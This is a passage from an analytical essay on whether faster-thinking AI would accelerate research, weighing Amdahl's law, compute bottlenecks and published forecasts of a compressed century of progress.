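The Second World War is the reply's best evidence that ordinary research runs much slower than physical limits allow. In six years, engineers produced radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers. By the reply's admittedly subjective estimate, innovation ran at three or four times its pre-war rate. Physical processes such as chemical reactions and metal fatigue were no faster in wartime, but governments spent more, hired more scientists and gave them urgent reasons to work hard.

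### The arithmetic of waiting

Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra processors can shorten a job, applies to research too. Suppose a ten-year drug project consists of eight years of thinking and two years of waiting for cells, animals and patients. If the researchers think 1,000 times faster, the eight years shrink to about three days, but the two years remain, so the project takes about a fifth as long. If they think a million times faster, they save less than three more days.

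In general, if waiting takes up a share w of a project and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s).

| Share of the project that is waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Limit at any speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
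| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5.0 times | 5 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 19.6 times | 20 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 91 times | 100 times |

If Kelly is right that thinking is a small part of science, the top row is the realistic one, and fast thinking alone hardly matters. To fit a century of progress into a decade, research must become ten times faster, so waiting must make up less than a tenth of the time research takes now. For minds that think 100 times as fast as people, waiting can make up at most 9% of that time. Minds that think ten times as fast could reach that pace only if research involved no waiting.

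Only waits on the critical path delay a project. A biologist can work on something else while her cells grow, so science as a whole doesn't lose that time, but the project that needs the cells finishes no sooner.

The share of time spent waiting can also change. Fast thinkers could use some of their extra thought to shorten the waits. If better-planned experiments cut the drug project's two years of waiting to one, the project would finish ten times as fast instead of five. But the share could grow. Once researchers have solved the problems that mostly need thought, the remaining ones will involve more waiting, and researchers who have ideas a thousand times faster may have to queue for the same laboratories.

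*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research on the assumption that the share of tasks only people can do shrinks as technology improves. Each 1% improvement in technology reduces this share by μ%, and the arithmetic would be similar for a share made up of waits. Suppose that people must do 20% of the work at the start and that μ is 0.5. By the time technology is 100 times better, the share is 2%, and Amdahl's limit has risen from 5 to 50. If μ is only 0.1, the share is still nearly 13% and the limit is about 8. So a forecast that treats the share as fixed could be far too low or nearly right, depending on μ, which is very hard to know in advance.

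### The "compressed 21st century"

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts much of Kelly's objection but expects an enormous speedup. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he imagines an AI model that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He does not think it would transform the world in days, because cells, animals and people would not speed up, but he finds it equally implausible that it would add very little.

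Amodei borrows a way of thinking from economics to ask what limits progress once intelligence is plentiful. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from hiring more pilots. His candidates include the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects these to limit AI heavily at first, and AI to find ways around many of them later.

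He guesses that biology could speed up tenfold, making 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He estimates that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as a better microscope or a way to edit genes. He thinks these discoveries depend mainly on ingenuity, because the same few people often make several of them, and because many could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He also thinks many of the discoveries still to come don't depend on one another, so AI could work on them at the same time.

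CRISPR is good evidence that a shortage of ideas can delay a discovery for decades, but weaker evidence about how long the search would have taken a faster thinker. Biologists know of a great many oddities in bacteria, and only in hindsight can they tell which one would become a gene editor. A fast thinker in 1990 might have had the right idea along with many wrong ones, and would have needed experiments to tell them apart.

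Amodei doesn't predict a hundredfold speedup because experiments and new equipment need a certain number of successive tries, and each try takes time. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both would require research to go at least 100 times as fast as usual, but the longer period gives researchers many more chances to learn from mistakes. If each try takes six months, for example, there is time for two successive tries in one year and twenty in ten years, however many teams work side by side.

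He expects clinical trials to be less of an obstacle than they seem. Many are long because the drug barely works, so researchers need many patients to detect a benefit. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 worked well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

Amodei's boldest forecast for biology is that the human lifespan will double to about 150 years. No trial can show within ten years that people live to 150. He suggests that researchers will need reliable biological markers of ageing to see quickly whether a treatment works. Old blood samples from people who have since died could help researchers test whether a marker predicts an ordinary lifespan, but, as Kelly argued about simulations, they would still have to wait to find out whether a drug that improves the marker also lengthens life.

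Speed contributes less to this forecast than Amodei's description of the AI suggests. At ten times human speed, the lower end of his range, faster thinking alone could produce a tenfold acceleration only if experiments took no time. His forecast also relies on millions of copies working in parallel and on better ideas about what to try.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) extend the forecast from biology to technology in general. They think advanced AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this pace, they compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into a decade. On that timeline, pilots first cross the Pacific nonstop in late 1925, astronauts land on the Moon in mid-1929, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

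Their argument depends on the total amount of research effort, which can grow in several ways besides faster thinking. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computing power that developers use to train leading models has grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year, and better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Anthropic informally estimates that improvements after the main training add another factor of three. These three factors multiply to about 40 a year, and none of them measures how fast a model thinks.

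MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. This hardly matters at first, because AI does so little of the world's research. But once AI's research effort matches people's, the world's total will begin to grow at AI's rate. If human effort grows by 4% a year, AI's effort would grow 21-fold every year at 500 times that rate, and 1,000-fold in under two and a half years.

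The weak point is the step from effort to progress. Solomonoff assumed in 1985 that twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast, but economists usually expect less. Even if the pace of progress rose only with the cube root of effort, though, a thousandfold increase in effort would make progress ten times as fast. That would be enough to fit a century of progress into a decade, provided that a lack of effort had been holding progress back.

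MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains from AI in mathematics, computer science and other subjects where researchers can rely on reasoning or simulation, and smaller gains in particle physics and drug development. Some delays come from rules. The US drug regulator has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and its meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, a delay that a different rule could have shortened but faster thinking would not have.

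They also worry about what happens to people in a world that speeds up around them. If everything accelerated equally, as in Hutter's simulated society, history would take the same course in less time. But human thought and political institutions would not accelerate. In the compressed version of 1962, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. It is as if technology had developed at its normal pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

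### Invention, adoption and growth

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products from it and getting people to adopt them. Adoption can go only as fast as people and organisations change their habits, however quickly new methods are invented. For example, factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, nearly forty years after the first central power station opened.

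This is a strong argument about when inventions change people's lives, but a weaker one about when researchers make them. A cure for Alzheimer's disease could exist in 2035 even if most patients had to wait until 2045 for it. Amodei also points out that medicine has a better record than most fields of putting its inventions to use.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* gives a different reason to expect less from faster research. It attributes about half of US productivity growth to investment in more equipment and buildings, and only about a tenth to private research and development. If AI made private research ten times as productive and changed nothing else, research would contribute as much growth as all sources combined do now, and total productivity growth would be only 1.9 times as high. Even that may be an overestimate, because research needs laboratories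 and instruments as well as researchers.

Economic growth is an imperfect measure of what Amodei predicts, since a drug that ends a common disease may add little to national income. But the calculation is strong evidence against any claim that fast research alone would soon make everyone rich.

### The slow corporation

AI research should involve less waiting than biology, because its experiments run on computers. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) try to estimate how much fast researchers would speed up AI research. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total amount of computing.

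| Company | Researchers and engineers | Quality of staff | Time to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | Nobody better than today's median | 1 week |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | Like that of a leading AI company | 1 year |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | All world-class | 50 years |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year. A factor of three in that speed comes from working around the clock.

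Greenblatt and Lifland begin with SlowCorp, because people find it easier to imagine losing time than gaining it. With one week to think and a year's worth of computing, SlowCorp would waste much of the computing on badly planned experiments. They guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in at most a tenth of its year. They argue that speeding researchers up should help about as much as slowing them down hurts, so AutomatedCorp should make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Their best guess is 20 times.

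They deliberately give little weight to staff numbers. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many staff as NormalCorp, and NormalCorp has five times as many as SlowCorp, but they treat the two increases as equally useful because larger teams duplicate more work. By their formula, each increase multiplies output by about three. AutomatedCorp also has 50 times as much working time, so it would progress about 160 times as fast as NormalCorp if only labour mattered. They guess only 20 times as fast because the amount of computing stays the same.

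The argument fails if adding speed helps less than removing it hurts. Greenblatt and Lifland discuss the example of a wheat field, which produces far less with a hundredth of the water but hardly any more with a hundred times as much. They doubt that AI research works this way, because the computing available for it grew more than ten millionfold in about 12 years without becoming useless. They also imagine aliens whose researchers are 50 times slower than ours. Our companies would look like AutomatedCorp to the aliens, who could use the same reasoning to doubt that our speed would help. Greenblatt and Lifland think people would need some special reason to expect the benefits of speed to run out at the human level.

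The example of the aliens is a good reason not to assume that human speed is a natural limit, but it doesn't make the original guess about SlowCorp more reliable. Some readers objected that SlowCorp would do badly mainly because today's methods suit today's mix of people and chips. A company that had always had slow researchers would have learned to use its computing power with little human attention, for example by letting programs search through thousands of designs. It might then lose much less than nine-tenths of its progress, and by the same reasoning AutomatedCorp would gain less.

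Even if algorithms improved 20 times as fast, AI as a whole would not, since models also improve when developers train them with more computing power. If AutomatedCorp's researchers did speed up their work more than twentyfold, Greenblatt and Lifland would expect at least three years' worth of overall AI progress in the first year.

### Whether computing power caps the gain

Whether faster thinking brings the future closer depends largely on whether researchers can make up for scarce computing by thinking harder. A researcher with more time can plan an experiment carefully, test ideas on a small model first and drop the least promising ones, but still needs computing to run the experiments that remain.

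Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. If pay rises 1% relative to the price of computing, and companies respond by using more than 1% more computing per employee, computing and labour are substitutes, and a company with plenty of one can get by with less of the other. If the response is smaller than 1%, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve.

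Whitfill and Wu's basic calculation gives a response of 2.58%, which means computing and labour can easily replace each other. But researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the latest models, and such experiments have become more expensive as models have grown. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, the response fell to about zero. On that estimate, a thousand times as much thinking would achieve nothing without more experiments.

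Whether software alone could drive an intelligence explosion depends heavily on which estimate is right. If computing and labour are substitutes, Whitfill and Wu consider such an explosion possible. If they are complements, it can happen only if each advance in algorithms makes the next one so much easier that human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, a condition Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

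Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter. Both come from only 27 yearly records, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing for research as for training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This fixes the number of large experiments by assumption, as they acknowledge, so the estimate near zero could be badly wrong. By contrast, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The ratios of research to training in the two sources differ by a factor of 27, though the sources may define research differently.

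Small experiments might loosen the limit. If a result on a small model also holds for a large one, a company can run 1,000 experiments at a thousandth of full size for the price of one large run. But some methods that help small models do nothing for large ones, or make them worse, so developers still test their best ideas near full size. Those tests take time as well as chips, which adds to what Ord calls the generation time, however fast the researchers think.

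### Code, releases and the pace of research

By 2026 researchers could measure some of these effects. The largest increases are in the amount of code. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that the lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues found that pull requests, the batches of changes that programmers submit for review, were at 2.09 times their baseline. The number of lines is a poor measure of the code's value, since AI can easily write a long program where a short one would do.

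Finished software has increased much less. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. Amdahl's law shows how a large gain at one stage can lead to a small one at the end. If coding had taken up about 36% of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else would raise releases by 30%. Even instant coding would raise them by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review it and test it. This calculation is crude, since coding activity is not the same as coding speed and 180% is the highest figure.

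Technical workers surveyed by METR said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, gave a figure of roughly four times. Both figures are workers' own estimates, and workers may remember the hours they saved better than the hours they spent checking.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports no sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress due to AI. This is compatible with a fourfold gain in productivity on part of the work. By Amdahl's law, the overall pace would still less than double if the work that AI did not speed up took more than a third of the original time. Waiting for experiments could easily take that long.

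AI has also made only modest direct improvements to AI so far. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues report that models usually beat people at well-defined optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but that models often fail at complicated debugging.

### How strong the feedback is

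Cunningham and colleagues combine such figures to estimate whether AI research is already feeding on itself. They want to know when AI progress would keep accelerating without any more people or chips. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number, and multiply three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve, in the long run, when research effort rises by 1% (about 1%);
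- how much research effort rises when models gain one point on the index (about 9%, judging by what engineers report);
- how many points models gain when algorithms become more efficient (about 6.5 for each unit on a logarithmic scale, in which one unit is a factor of 2.7).

The product is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. A 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of about 0.6%, then another of about 0.35%, and so on, until the total approaches 2.4%. The feedback more than doubles the effect of each improvement but then dies away. For acceleration to continue, the product must exceed 1, which requires each point on the index to raise research effort by at least 15%.

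Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and it is very sensitive to its inputs. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, as one estimate they list suggests, and effort still triples, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the feedback would already be strong enough. On the other hand, OpenAI stated in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, each unit of it achieves less, and the threshold is higher than 15%. They also think the 9% has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

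Such an acceleration could still be short, because Amdahl's law applies here too. If training a model involves two processes that each take half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them, progress will speed up briefly and then stall until somebody improves the other. Some processes also have a limit on how much they can improve. If a chip already spends half its time on useful work, better software can at most double its output.

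Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow abilities that AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad ones that the rest of the economy can use. Like Ord, they think rapid progress might be largely confined to work that a program can check, which would leave out running a hospital or developing a drug. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten of whom reported that AI had had no effect on their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.
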